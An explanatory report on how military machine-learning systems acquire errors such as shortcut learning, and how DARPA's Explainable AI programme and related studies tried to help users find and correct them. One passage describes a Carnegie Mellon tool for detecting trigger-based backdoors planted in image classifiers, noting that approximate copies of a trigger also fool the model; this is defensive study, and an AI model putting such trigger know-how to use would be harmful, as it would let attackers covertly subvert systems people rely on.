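# Explaining and correcting what military AI systems have learned

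## What a learned error is and what correcting it takes

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find vehicles in drone and satellite images, sort intelligence reports and steer unmanned craft. Developers build many of these systems with machine learning, in which they show a program many examples and let it adjust itself until its outputs match the answers they want. Such a program can learn things that are false, and the people who depend on it in the field often cannot find out what it has learned or correct it. Defence research agencies have therefore funded systems that explain their outputs to users, and tools that let users correct what a system has learned wrongly. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) gave bidders for a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, a set of user questions that included "How do I correct an error?"

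The operator is the person who uses a system for a military task, such as an analyst who watches drone footage. The developer is the person or company that built and trained the system. Errors usually appear while the operator is using the system, but usually only the developer can change it.

### Learned errors and other faults

A learned error is a false association, fact, rule or habit of action that a system acquired in training. For example, a truck detector might be trained on photographs that show nearly all the trucks on sand or asphalt. The detector may learn to treat dark ground as part of what a truck looks like, and it will then miss trucks on snow. One learned error can produce any number of wrong outputs, so an operator who overrules them one at a time will have to keep doing so.

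Other faults can look the same on the screen. If the detector misses a truck half hidden by a tree and finds it again in the next frame, that is a one-off mistake with no pattern to repair. If ice covers the lens, the fault is in the sensor. Someone should clean the lens, and retraining on the blurred pictures could do harm. If a database still lists a bridge that artillery destroyed last week, the record was true when someone entered it and now needs updating. The boundary between outdated information and a learned error is not sharp. When an enemy repaints its trucks, an association that was correct in training becomes false even though the detector hasn't changed.

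*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) sorts faults by whether they arise in the training data, the model itself, or the inputs the model receives at test time. Training photos that show trucks only on sand are a data fault, and an iced lens is a test-time fault. The distinction matters because each kind of fault needs a different repair.

Researchers call the snow type of error shortcut learning. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) describes this as the tendency of deep models to exploit easy rules that have no causal basis and that fail when conditions shift, and gives reliance on backgrounds as a common form. Average accuracy can hide shortcuts. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) points out that it may be high while performance on some subgroup is unacceptably low. If trucks on snow make up 2% of a test set, a detector that misses 60%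 of them loses only 1.2 points of overall accuracy.

Maven, a real US military system that finds potential targets in imagery, shows a similar pattern. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting from 2024, its training data emphasised deserts, and its success rate dropped in other environments. A user who sees such a drop can tell that something is wrong outside the desert, but not which association is responsible or whether the system simply had too few examples of forests and towns.

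### How training stores an association

A neural network is a long calculation. An image enters as a list of numbers, the network multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes them through many further layers of the same kind, and ends with a score for "truck". Training sets the weights. The developer's software feeds in an image with a known answer, measures the error L of the score, and moves each weight w a small step in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

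new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

where η is the size of the step and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error grows as the weight grows. The software repeats this over the whole collection of images, usually many times. Nothing in the formula separates a feature that makes an object a truck from a feature that merely accompanies trucks in the photographs. If dark ground helps to lower the error, its weight goes up.

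A toy detector with two weights makes the result visible. Suppose training arrives at

score = 2 × (boxy outline) + 1.5 × (dark ground) − 2.5

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and a score above zero raises an alarm. A truck on asphalt scores 1 and sets off the alarm. A truck on snow scores −0.5 and goes unreported. In the toy, anyone can see the trouble and repair it by hand: set the weight for dark ground to 0 and the constant to −1, and trucks score 1 on any surface while empty ground scores −1.

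This is not possible in real networks. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of weights, and these generally have no straightforward interpretation in terms of the problem the model is meant to solve. The association with dark ground is normally spread over many weights, which also help to recognise other things.

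People can read the contents of rules and knowledge bases, find a faulty line and rewrite it. A rule might read "if an object is warmer than its surroundings and longer than five metres, flag it as a vehicle". A knowledge base is a collection of statements, such as the load that a certain bridge will bear, ideally with their provenance, a record of each statement's source. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, could explain a conclusion by printing the chain of rules that led to it, although the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that such explanations often gave people more than they wanted to know. The Department of Defense regards such rule-based AI as "just software" for testing purposes. However, nobody has managed to write rules that recognise a truck in raw pixels as well as a trained network does. A readable rule can also be wrong, or can disrupt other rules that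 depend on it.

### The five steps of a correction

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey of work on language software, defines its subject as fixing or mitigating bugs in a trained model through human feedback on explanations. Someone must first notice that there is a bug, and someone must check the repair afterwards, so that a full correction takes five steps:

1. Notice the wrong output.
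2. Explain it: obtain some account of why the system produced it.
3. Locate the cause in the data, the rules, the stored facts or the weights.
4. Change something.
5. Test the result, on other cases as well as the one that prompted the complaint.

Misses are harder to notice than false alarms because the system shows the operator a picture of an empty field when it raises a false alarm, but nothing when it misses a truck. It may take a second sensor or a patrol to reveal the miss.

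An explanation is whatever the system shows a person about why it produced an output. For images, it is often a heat map over the pixels that supposedly mattered most. A faithful explanation identifies what actually caused the output, but many explanations don't. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* warns that heat maps can change under small disturbances of the image, and that a model may rely on features no human would notice. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* found cases where the heat maps for unfamiliar kinds of input looked much like those from a model trained on such inputs, so a person judging by eye could miss the fault. Fast operations also leave little time for explanations, and the National Academies' committee expected explanations to help mostly before or after the action, by improving people's understanding for next time.

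Even a faithful heat map does not show what caused an error. If it highlights the snow around a truck the system missed, the training set may have lacked trucks on snow, someone may have labelled such trucks wrongly, or the camera may have overexposed the scene.

### Where the change goes, and who can make it

| Place of change | Truck example | Who can normally make it | Effect on later outputs |
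|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Mark the missed truck by hand | Operator | None |
| Training data | Add labelled photographs of trucks on snow, then retrain | Operator can supply labels; developer retrains | Broad, and hard to predict exactly |
| Rule | "On snow, send every warm object to an analyst" | Developer, or an operator with a suitable interface | Wherever the rule applies |
| Stored fact | Correct the recorded length of a truck type | Whoever has permission to edit the database | Wherever the system looks the fact up |
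| Weights | Alter them directly, without full retraining | Specialist developer | Intended cases, and possibly unrelated ones |

Changing only the output is an output correction, which overrules one answer or action without changing what the system has learned. A change in any of the other places is a lasting correction if it alters later outputs. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), an interview study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and its work with Maven, describes examples of both. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather shifted and consulted developers, who improved it across weather conditions. On other occasions, operators who saw accuracy fall switched algorithms off, which protected them from bad outputs but did not change what the algorithms had learned.

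Some researchers want the person in the field to be able to correct a system, not just switch it off. In *Weakly Supervised Test-Time Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024), an operator supplies rough labels that guide a detector as it adapts to a new environment. The method outperformed existing ones, most of which work without human help. *Continual Error Correction on Low-Resource Devices* (2025) lets the user of a small device correct a misclassification with as little as one labelled example. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) observes that such methods differ in their assumptions and in the kind of supervision and computing power they need, which makes it hard to choose among them.

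### Tests of a lasting correction

After a correction, the system must correctly handle the case the operator pointed out. The correction should also generalise to related cases that nobody pointed out, such as trucks on frost or trucks on snow at dusk. It should have few side effects, meaning cases the system got right before and now gets wrong. The correction should still hold after the system's next update.

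Researchers who edit single facts inside language models measure much the same things. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) calls them reliability (the model gives the new answer to the original question), generalizability (it gives the new answer when the question is reworded) and locality (its answers to unrelated questions do not change). *SCAN* (2026) also checks whether editing has damaged the model's general reasoning and knowledge.

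A repair can correct the intended error and still damage unrelated answers. *KLOD* (2026) reports on 3,000 successive edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct, a language model. Two methods based on further training got the edited facts right, but on one set of test questions they scored only 1.87 and 1.83 for locality, which measures whether unrelated answers stay unchanged. The paper's own method, designed to protect those answers, scored 99.70 for reliability (accuracy on the edited facts) and 44.75 for locality, which is far better than the other two methods but still less than half of a perfect locality score.

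Edits may also not survive further training. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that later training weakens edited facts more than facts learned in the original training. The paper suggests that an edit is stored in a few layers and tied to one wording, while original training spreads a fact more widely. The effect varied in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), where one editing method lost a larger share of its edits as the number of edits grew, while in another trial, with 1,000 edited facts, the success rate rose by 3.37 percentage points after further training.

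*Stable but Wrong* (2026) measures a shortcut in an image classifier before and after a repair. The classifier, which labels small photographs, had learned to respond to a meaningless patch. When the researchers added the patch to 9,000 test images, the predicted class changed in 33.5% of them, compared with 1.2% for a model without the flaw. Updating the classifier on relevant counterexamples cut that share to about 10.1% and raised accuracy on automobiles from 48.3% to 80.5%. However, the patch still changed the repaired model's predictions about eight times as often as it changed those of the model without the flaw.

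The same experiment included updates on random images and on matched images without the false cue, because any extra training might have helped a little. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses a similar control. In its method, a person accepts or rejects artificially altered images for use in training. The researchers also ran a "random teacher" that accepted or rejected images by chance, to test whether the person's judgement added anything.

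### An invented example: trucks on snow

The numbers in this example are invented. Testers give the truck detector 1,000 images of snowy ground, of which 100 show a truck and 900 show none. It misses 60 trucks and raises 9 false alarms. Operators then label the trucks it missed in earlier footage, and developers retrain it. On the same 1,000 images, it now misses 15 trucks and raises 45 false alarms. In service, the detector processes 10,000 such images a day, of which 100 show a truck.

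| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks found, of 100 (test and daily stream) | 40 | 85 |
| False alarms in the test (900 empty images) | 9 | 45 |
| False alarms per day (9,900 empty images) | 99 | 495 |
| Share of daily alarms that show a truck | 29% | 15% |

After the repair, the detector finds 45 more trucks a day but raises 396 more false alarms, or 8.8 for each extra truck. Overall accuracy does not help in judging this trade-off. It rises from 93.1% to 94.0% in the test but falls from 98.4% to 94.9% in the daily stream, where trucks are rarer and a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate.

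The repair was worth making if missing a truck is worse than checking nine false alarms, and if someone has time to check them. At half a minute each, checking the extra alarms takes a little over three hours a day. If nobody has that time, analysts may start to skip alarms and will then miss some of the 45 trucks again. If alarms led to strikes without a careful human check, neither the repaired detector nor the original, with its 99 false alarms a day, would be defensible.

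It is also unclear whether retraining has improved what the detector has learned about trucks. Anyone can find more trucks by lowering the score at which the detector raises an alarm, which brings more false alarms and changes none of the weights. For a fair comparison, testers would raise the retrained detector's alarm score until it again gives 9 false alarms on the 900 empty images, and then count the trucks it finds. If it finds 70, retraining has removed a good part of the learned error. If it finds 40, the operators' labels achieved no more than lowering the alarm score would have. Nine is a small count, and another 900 images might well have given 5 or 15, so the testers need more empty images before they trust the daily estimate. They also need images of trucks on sand, to check for side effects, and images that the developers have never seen. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires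 the Department of Defense's own testers to take this last precaution.

### Why armed forces want correctable systems

Commercial developers can often wait for more data and issue a new version. Armed forces are in a worse position, partly because their data is worse. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that operational military images are of lower quality than civilian ones and cover a much smaller range of environments. A force that buys a model from a third party may also know little about its training data. For some missions, no training data exists. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) proposes that machines learn such missions on site, from a handful of operator demonstrations.

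Adversaries also change what they do. DAIS's *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, from a US–UK research alliance, concludes from this that military AI will have to learn during operations. CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* reports that Ukraine's large collection of labelled battlefield images reflects constant changes on the battlefield, which is part of why the collection is valuable.

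Finally, the developer may be far away when the enemy finds a weakness. *War Elephants* (2024) observes that soldiers often cannot change the behaviour of a model that an enemy has learned to fool, and recommends that operators be able to switch to another model. Switching is quick and needs no engineer, but it helps only if the replacement does not share the weakness, and it leaves the learned error in the original model. Letting operators alter the model itself might correct that error, but an enemy who stages misleading scenes, or an operator who mislabels real ones, could then teach the model something false.

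## DARPA's Explainable AI programme: helping users find errors

DARPA's Explainable AI programme (XAI) ran from May 2017 to 2021. It paid universities and companies to build machine-learning systems that explain their outputs to the people who use them, such as an analyst who receives recommendations or an operator who sends an unmanned aircraft on a mission. Most of the work concerned noticing, explaining and locating errors, and DARPA treated changing the system as optional.

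### Teams, test problems and strategies

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the programme at about its halfway point. Eleven teams were developing explainable systems. Another team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, including what it takes for an explanation of a complex system to satisfy a person. The US Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. In his briefing to bidders, Gunning had estimated that a developer team would cost roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year.

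The test problems came from two areas. In data analysis, a system searches video, images and text for items of interest, and an analyst decides which of its finds to report. Such systems raise many false alarms, and the analyst must judge whether each find supports or contradicts a hypothesis. In autonomy, an operator directs a simulated agent such as a drone. The agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. It learns this policy through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results over many trials. The operator reviews what the agent did and decides which tasks to give it next. Five teams worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomy and three on both.

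DARPA began the programme believing that the most accurate methods, such as deep neural networks, are the hardest to explain, and that methods people can follow, such as decision trees, are less accurate. Gunning labelled his chart of this trade-off "notional" because it illustrates the idea and doesn't plot measurements. The programme pursued three strategies for making systems explainable without losing accuracy.

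Deep explanation modifies a neural network, or adds to it, so that it produces explanations along with its answers. A team at Raytheon BBN, a defence research company, matched individual units inside a network to things people have words for, such as wheels and handlebars. When those units responded to a picture, the system could label the object a bicycle and give the user the reason, which was that it had two wheels and handlebars.

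Interpretable models are readable from the start. Gunning and Aha give an early example, the Bayesian rule list, which learns a short series of if-then rules and attaches a probability to each. One rule might be "if the object is boxy and the ground is dark, then it is a truck (90%)", and an analyst who read it would see at once that the model was mistakenly using the ground to identify trucks.

Model induction leaves the original system unchanged and experiments on it from outside. Charles River Analytics, a US company, first searched a trained network for signs of concepts that users had defined. It then ran the network with and without each concept and recorded how the output changed. It used the results to build a simpler model of which concepts cause which outputs, and turned that model into a narrative for the user. The company tried this on a pedestrian detector and on an agent that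 plays the Atari game Amidar. The narrative is an approximation and covers only the concepts that someone thought to test. For example, a narrative about a truck detector won't mention dark ground if nobody lists it as a concept.

### Where correction stood in the plan

Gunning's 2016 briefing lists what explanations should do for a user. The last item, marked "(perhaps)", is to convey how to correct the system's mistakes. Three years later, Gunning and Aha used similar wording, writing that explanations would "perhaps permit users to correct the system's mistakes". Their definition of explainable AI requires a system to explain its reasons, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future, but does not mention correction.

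A diagram in both documents shows the gap. It lists six questions from the user of an ordinary system, including the one quoted earlier about correcting an error, and six statements in reply from the user of an explainable system. The statement that matches the question about correction is "I know why you erred". An analyst who knows that a detector relies on dark ground knows why it erred, but still has no way to stop it from relying on dark ground.

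The framework for evaluating explanations had five headings: user satisfaction, the user's mental model (their understanding of how the system works), task performance, trust, and "Correctability (Extra Credit)". The last included identifying errors, correcting errors and continuous training. Gunning and Aha reprint this framework, but their table of measures for the actual evaluations omits correctability. The table covers model accuracy, explanation quality, satisfaction, mental model, task performance, and appropriate trust and reliance. Matt Turek, who took over the programme, summarised its user studies in 2021, and his slides (Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*) give no score for correctability either.

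Some teams went beyond what the evaluations required. Groups at Berkeley, Texas and UCLA built systems that take advice or corrections from users, and the Palo Alto Research Center planned a module that would let test pilots refine and train a drone's controller. However, Turek's slide on the users of explanations shows the usual division of labour, in which developers use explanations to modify the system, while service members use them to make decisions and justify actions.

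### How the programme tested explanations

For the first round of evaluations, the Naval Research Laboratory gave the teams a template with four conditions, and each team ran an experiment on a problem it had chosen.

| Condition | System | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| With explanation | New explainable system | An explanation of every output |
| Partial explanation | New explainable system | Explanations with some features removed |
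| Without explanation | New explainable system | Outputs only |
| Control | Best existing system that cannot explain itself | Outputs only |

Comparing the new system with and without its explanations shows whether the explanations help. If users do worse with the new system without explanations than with the control, the developers have probably given up accuracy to make the system explainable. The partial condition helps identify which part of an explanation is useful. None of the conditions varied whether users could change the system, so the design could not measure how much corrections help.

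Two parts of the original plan changed. Gunning had wanted all the teams to face common test problems in the second phase, and had warned bidders against problems tailored to a single project. By 2019 the plan was for the developers and the evaluator to select the problems, and Turek's summary reports no result on a shared test. Without one, we can't tell whether Raytheon's explanations of photographs work better than Charles River's narratives. Gunning had also asked the psychology team for a computational model, meaning software that would predict how effective an explanation would be. Developers could have used it to screen explanations before trying them on people. The schedule in Gunning and Aha's article lists only a "final model of explanation". The initial version they print is a diagram in which an explanation improves the user's mental model, which in turn improves performance and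 leads to appropriate trust. Researchers can use the diagram to decide what to measure at each stage, but not to predict which explanation will succeed.

The programme therefore depended on tests with people, about 12,700 of them by Turek's count. Researchers guided 1,900 participants through an experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked through one alone, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Online workers can show whether an explanation is intelligible, but they are a weak substitute for an analyst with years of experience of drone footage. DARPA's later CLARA programme has lighter requirements for human studies.

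Turek draws several conclusions from these studies. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, though people can also like a false explanation. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for the user to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could reduce it. The measures could also change over time, so a single session may be a poor guide to how people will work with a system over months.

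The most important conclusion for finding errors is that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. The size of the benefit remains unclear, because Turek gives no figures and the one report he cites for the user studies dates from May 2019 and covers the first phase.

### Explanations and appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Gunning and Aha include it among their measures. It needs separate counts of right outputs accepted and wrong outputs rejected, because an explanation can improve one and worsen the other. In the following invented example, an analyst reviews 100 outputs, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

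| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong outputs rejected, of 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Good decisions, of 100 | 80 | 82 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 | 16 |

Here the explanations make the analyst more likely to accept an output, whether or not it is right. The analyst makes two more good decisions in total but accepts six more wrong outputs. An evaluator who looked only at the total would call the explanations a success. If a wrong output could send a patrol to the wrong village, most commanders would prefer the analyst without explanations.

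A questionnaire about trust would show that this analyst trusts the system more, but not that the trust is less justified. Turek reports that letting users give advice to a self-driving car raised their trust much more than explanations did. Judging whether that trust was appropriate would require measuring how often users stepped in when the car was about to make a mistake, and how often they did so when it wasn't.

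In a study by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, radiologists used a system that looks for pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) and explains its answer by showing similar cases from its training data. According to Turek, they could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. They had learned how the algorithm behaves, which is the purpose of an explanation. But to reject a wrong answer, a radiologist also has to know or suspect the correct diagnosis.

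### What saliency maps show

Several of the teams used heat maps, which researchers call saliency maps. One way to make such a map is to hide a part of the image and see how far the score falls:

importance of a part = score of the full image − score with that part hidden

The toy truck detector described earlier gives 2 points for a boxy outline and 1.5 for dark ground, and a truck on asphalt scores 1. Hiding the outline lowers the score to −1, and hiding the ground lowers it to −0.5. The map therefore gives the outline an importance of 2 and the ground an importance of 1.5, so anyone who looks at it can see that the detector relies on the ground.

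A truck on snow scores −0.5, and the detector misses it. Hiding the outline lowers the score to −2.5, so the outline again has an importance of 2. Hiding the snow does not change the score, because the picture had no dark ground to hide. The map therefore highlights only the truck. An operator who asks for an explanation only after a failure sees a map suggesting that the detector relied on the right part of the picture. The evidence of the learned error is in the pictures that the detector got right, which nobody has a reason to inspect.

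Real maps are harder to interpret than this one, and people tend to read stories into them. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used saliency maps to explain agents trained by reinforcement learning. They found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They proposed treating each explanation as a hypothesis and testing it by changing the game and observing what the agent does. For instance, if a map suggests that an agent is responding to an enemy, moving the enemy should change the agent's behaviour. After testing three types of map on Atari games, they concluded that saliency maps are better for exploring an agent's behaviour than for explaining it. An equivalent test for the truck detector would be to paste the same truck onto sand, asphalt and snow and compare the scores.

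A tool from Carnegie Mellon University uses this kind of test to find errors that an attacker has planted. Someone who tampers with a classifier's training can make it give a wrong answer whenever a trigger, such as a coloured patch, appears in the picture. The tool makes small changes to images until the classifier's answer flips, and the changes often resemble the trigger. The user picks out a suspicious patch, inserts it into other images and checks whether the classifier gets those wrong too. Turek reports that, as of September 2020, a person with this tool did better than the automated detection systems of the time alone. The team also found that an approximate copy of the trigger was enough to fool the classifier, so people other than the original attacker can exploit the flaw. Once the tool confirms that a classifier is unsafe to use, someone else has to repair or replace it.

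### Comparing explanations of a game-playing agent

The programme's most direct evidence on finding errors comes from Oregon State University. The team there wanted users to be able to say when they would let an AI agent make decisions for them, and used strategy games as a stand-in for military operations.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested two kinds of explanation on 124 people without training in AI. In their game, an agent controls a tank and chooses which of four surrounding quadrants to attack. A saliency map showed which parts of the game most influenced the agent. Reward bars showed the gains and losses it predicted from each possible action, with a separate bar for each type of reward. One group saw the map, another the bars, a third both and a fourth neither. Participants tried to predict each of the agent's 14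 decisions before seeing it. At the end they described in writing how they thought the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

Only the group that saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues' summary of the whole series of studies, *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, reports that the reward bars helped people predict the agent's decisions more than the saliency maps did, but in every group success varied widely from one decision to the next, and nobody seemed to get better with practice. A person could therefore describe the agent fairly well in general and still fail to predict what it would do in a particular case, which an operator needs to do when deciding whether to step in.

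The team suspected that part of the trouble lay in the agent. It had learned which actions tend to pay off but had no model of what would happen next, so it had no plan for an explanation to show. The researchers therefore built a second agent for a customised version of the game StarCraft II. Two players fight along two separate lanes, with a base at each end, and in each of up to 40 rounds they buy buildings that produce troops. The new agent chooses its purchases by looking ahead:

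1. It ranks the purchases it could make and keeps the 20 most promising.
2. For each of these, it considers the opponent's 10 most promising replies.
3. It predicts the state of the battlefield that would follow each pair of moves.
4. It repeats the process for one more round, with fewer options.
5. It estimates its chance of winning from each final state, and picks the purchase that leaves it best placed if the opponent replies as well as possible.

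The explanation is a diagram of this search, with possible purchases branching into predicted states. Dodge and colleagues point out that the full search tree completely captures the reasons for a decision, which makes it a faithful explanation in the terms used here, but it is far too large to read. In later experiments, users saw five of the 20 purchases: the best two, the worst two and one from the middle. The predictions in the tree come from neural networks, whose workings stay hidden. A user can see that the agent predicts two enemy tanks where only one is possible, but not what in its training led to that prediction.

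In a study of 22 people, 11 saw explanations from the agent that looks ahead and 11 from one that doesn't. The first group made 48 remarks about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, and the second made 20. The first group reported flaws in the reasoning 9 times, and the second 4 times. These counts are small, and a few talkative participants could account for much of the difference, but 10 of the 11 people in the first group made at least one remark about the reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 5 of 11 in the second. In their fuller account, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues add that participants could use the look-ahead explanations to show that some of the agent's predictions were false.

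### After-action review for AI

Participants in these studies had to work out how the agent reasoned and also how to go about examining it. The researchers thought that a set procedure would take away the second burden, and they took one from the US Army. Since the 1970s, soldiers have held after-action reviews following an exercise, in which they go over what was supposed to happen, what did happen and why. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, adapted the method to AI agents. A facilitator runs the review and one or more assessors judge the agent, in seven steps:

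1. The facilitator explains the domain, which here means the rules of the game.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. The facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen at a certain decision. In practice, the assessors write down what they expect the agent to do.
4. An assessor identifies what actually happened.
5. An assessor describes why it happened.
6. An assessor records what can be learned from this decision.
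7. After the last decision, an assessor draws the lessons from all of them together.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat for each decision under review. Asking for a prediction first is meant to make people think about the right action before they see the agent's choice, which they may otherwise simply accept.

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested whether the procedure helps people find faults. They distinguish a failure, a bad decision that the user can see, from a fault, the erroneous reasoning behind it. Their 65 participants had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and had never taken a course in AI. A coin toss assigned 33 of them to the after-action review and 32 to a comparison group. Both groups watched the same agent lose the same game and saw the same explanations of two of its decisions. Participants had to click on the parts of the explanation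 where the reasoning had gone wrong and describe the problem.

The explanations contained ten bugs. Half were in the agent's predictions of what would happen next. In one of these, a damaged base regained its health, which the rules don't allow. In another, the enemy had two soldiers of a powerful type after building a single factory that makes one per round. Most of the other bugs were in the agent's estimates of who would win. In one case it predicted a win although its own base had already fallen. In another it predicted a loss after a purchase almost identical to one it rated as a near-certain win.

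Both groups predicted the agent's next move and described what it did. The review group also had to write why they thought the agent had acted that way and what they would change. They could label each problem they found, and they had to finish one row of the explanation before moving to the next. For each bug, the researchers gave half the credit for marking the right place and half for describing the problem correctly.

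| Average per person | With after-action review | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified a bug | 18% | 12% |

People who followed the procedure found the equivalent of 2.3 bugs out of ten, nearly three times the 0.8 found by the others. Khanna and colleagues also state that the procedure made people almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but that figure is an odds ratio, which is higher here than the simple ratio of success rates.

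The review group also filed more useless reports. Subtracting the bugs found from the problems reported leaves roughly 11 wrong, incomplete or repeated reports per person in the review group, and five or six in the comparison group. About one in six reports identified a real bug with the procedure, an improvement on one in nine without it, but a developer would still have a lot of sorting to do. Pooling several people's reports would help with the missed bugs. Together, the members of the review group found all ten bugs, while those in the comparison group found nine.

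Several features of the experiment made the bugs easier to find than they would be in service. The participants knew that the agent would lose and that they were supposed to look for problems. The researchers exaggerated nine of the ten bugs because hardly anyone in the pilot studies noticed the subtle ones, and they showed participants only one part of the search tree, which contained all the evidence. They also chose bugs that were objectively wrong, mostly because they broke the rules of the game. Some of the more successful participants found them by checking the agent's arithmetic, for instance by counting soldiers and comparing the total with the picture. Such checks would not reveal that an agent that obeys every rule has misjudged how an enemy will react to a feint.

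It is also hard to tell which part of the procedure helped. Both groups made predictions, so prediction cannot explain the difference. The extra questions, the labels and the fixed order may all have contributed. Time may have too, because the review group spent significantly longer on each decision. The groups did not differ significantly in how demanding they found the work. Participants had between 10 and 40 minutes for each decision, so reviewing all 40 rounds of a long game would take between 7 and 27 hours. A unit that used the procedure after a mission would have to choose a few decisions to examine, and could miss errors in the rest.

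DARPA liked the results and, according to AIhub's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022), extended the team's funding by a year. In a study by Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), professional developers also used explanations to look for bugs in computer-vision models, and two-thirds succeeded. The two studies used different tasks and scoring, so the higher figure does not prove that developers are better at finding faults, though they can act on the ones they find.

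The game players could not correct the agent. When they wrote down what they would change about a decision, their answers went to the researchers and not to the agent, whose networks stayed frozen. Khanna and colleagues compare locating a fault to diagnosing a disease, which is necessary for a cure but may not be enough to produce one. Some of the faults look fixable. For example, a developer could add a rule that forbids a damaged base from regaining health. That would stop the agent from making this impossible prediction, but its network might have learned other false things about damage that don't break any rule.

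### Guided Zoom: a system that checks its own evidence

Berkeley's Guided Zoom does change wrong outputs, but without an operator. It uses an algorithm that researchers first developed for explanation to find the part of a picture on which a classifier based its decision. It then compares that evidence with the evidence the classifier acquired in training for the same answer. If the answer is a certain type of airliner, the question is whether the detail that decided the matter looks like the details that identified that airliner before. If the match is poor, another answer can take its place. Turek describes the method as particularly effective for classes that look very similar, such as variants of the same aircraft, and gives these accuracies:

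| Photographs | Ordinary network | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% |

In 1,000 aircraft photographs, Guided Zoom would reduce errors from 125 to 111. These are net figures, so the method may also have changed some right answers to wrong ones. Turek cites the results as evidence that work on explanation can make machine learning more accurate, and they support that claim.

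Guided Zoom shows little about correction by users, because no person supplies information at any point. The system takes a separate second look at each picture and overrules its first answer, so the method works like an output correction made by a machine. It also uses the training evidence as its standard. If nearly all the trucks in training stood on dark ground, dark ground is part of the evidence for a truck. Guided Zoom would then be likely to approve a false alarm on a dark car park, and nothing would prompt it to reconsider a truck on snow.

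## Systems that accept advice and corrections from users

Three teams in DARPA's programme let users influence a system as well as read its explanations. Berkeley built a driving model that takes advice in plain English. The University of Texas at Dallas built a system that recognises human activities and let users correct its underlying model. UCLA's robot scouts worked out a user's priorities from how the user answered the scouts' proposals. Berkeley reported that advice raised trust, but another experiment that the programme funded found that people who corrected a system trusted it less than people who didn't.

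### Advice to a self-driving car

Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, describe the Berkeley model. It has four parts:

1. An encoder divides the camera image into a grid of 18 by 32 cells and describes each cell with 256 numbers.
2. A text generator writes an observation about the scene, such as "the road is wet".
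3. A translator turns the observation into a command, such as "slow down".
4. A controller combines the command with the image and predicts the car's speed and its path over the next three seconds.

The command enters the controller as arithmetic. A small network converts the sentence into 256 numbers, u. The controller multiplies them, entry by entry, with the 256 numbers y_i that describe cell i of the image, and then weights the result:

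z_i = y_i ⊙ u

c_i = α_i × z_i

where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries and α_i is the share of the controller's attention that goes to cell i. The shares add up to 1. With two numbers per cell instead of 256, a cell with the values (2, 1) becomes (4, 0.5) under a command of (2, 0.5), but (1, 2) under a command of (0.5, 2). Because the controller calculates the shares from z_i, a new command changes both where the model looks and what it does with what it finds there.

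A person can replace either the model's observation or its command. If the person enters "The light is red" as the observation, the translator works out the command. The person can also enter a command directly, such as "Slow down." An earlier system, in *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles* (2019), also took momentary advice and drove more accurately with it, but a person had to supply the advice while the system was driving.

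Momentary advice is an output correction that acts one step before the output. It changes one input and none of the weights, so it does not last even for the rest of the drive. If the car fails to recognise another red light, someone has to advise it again.

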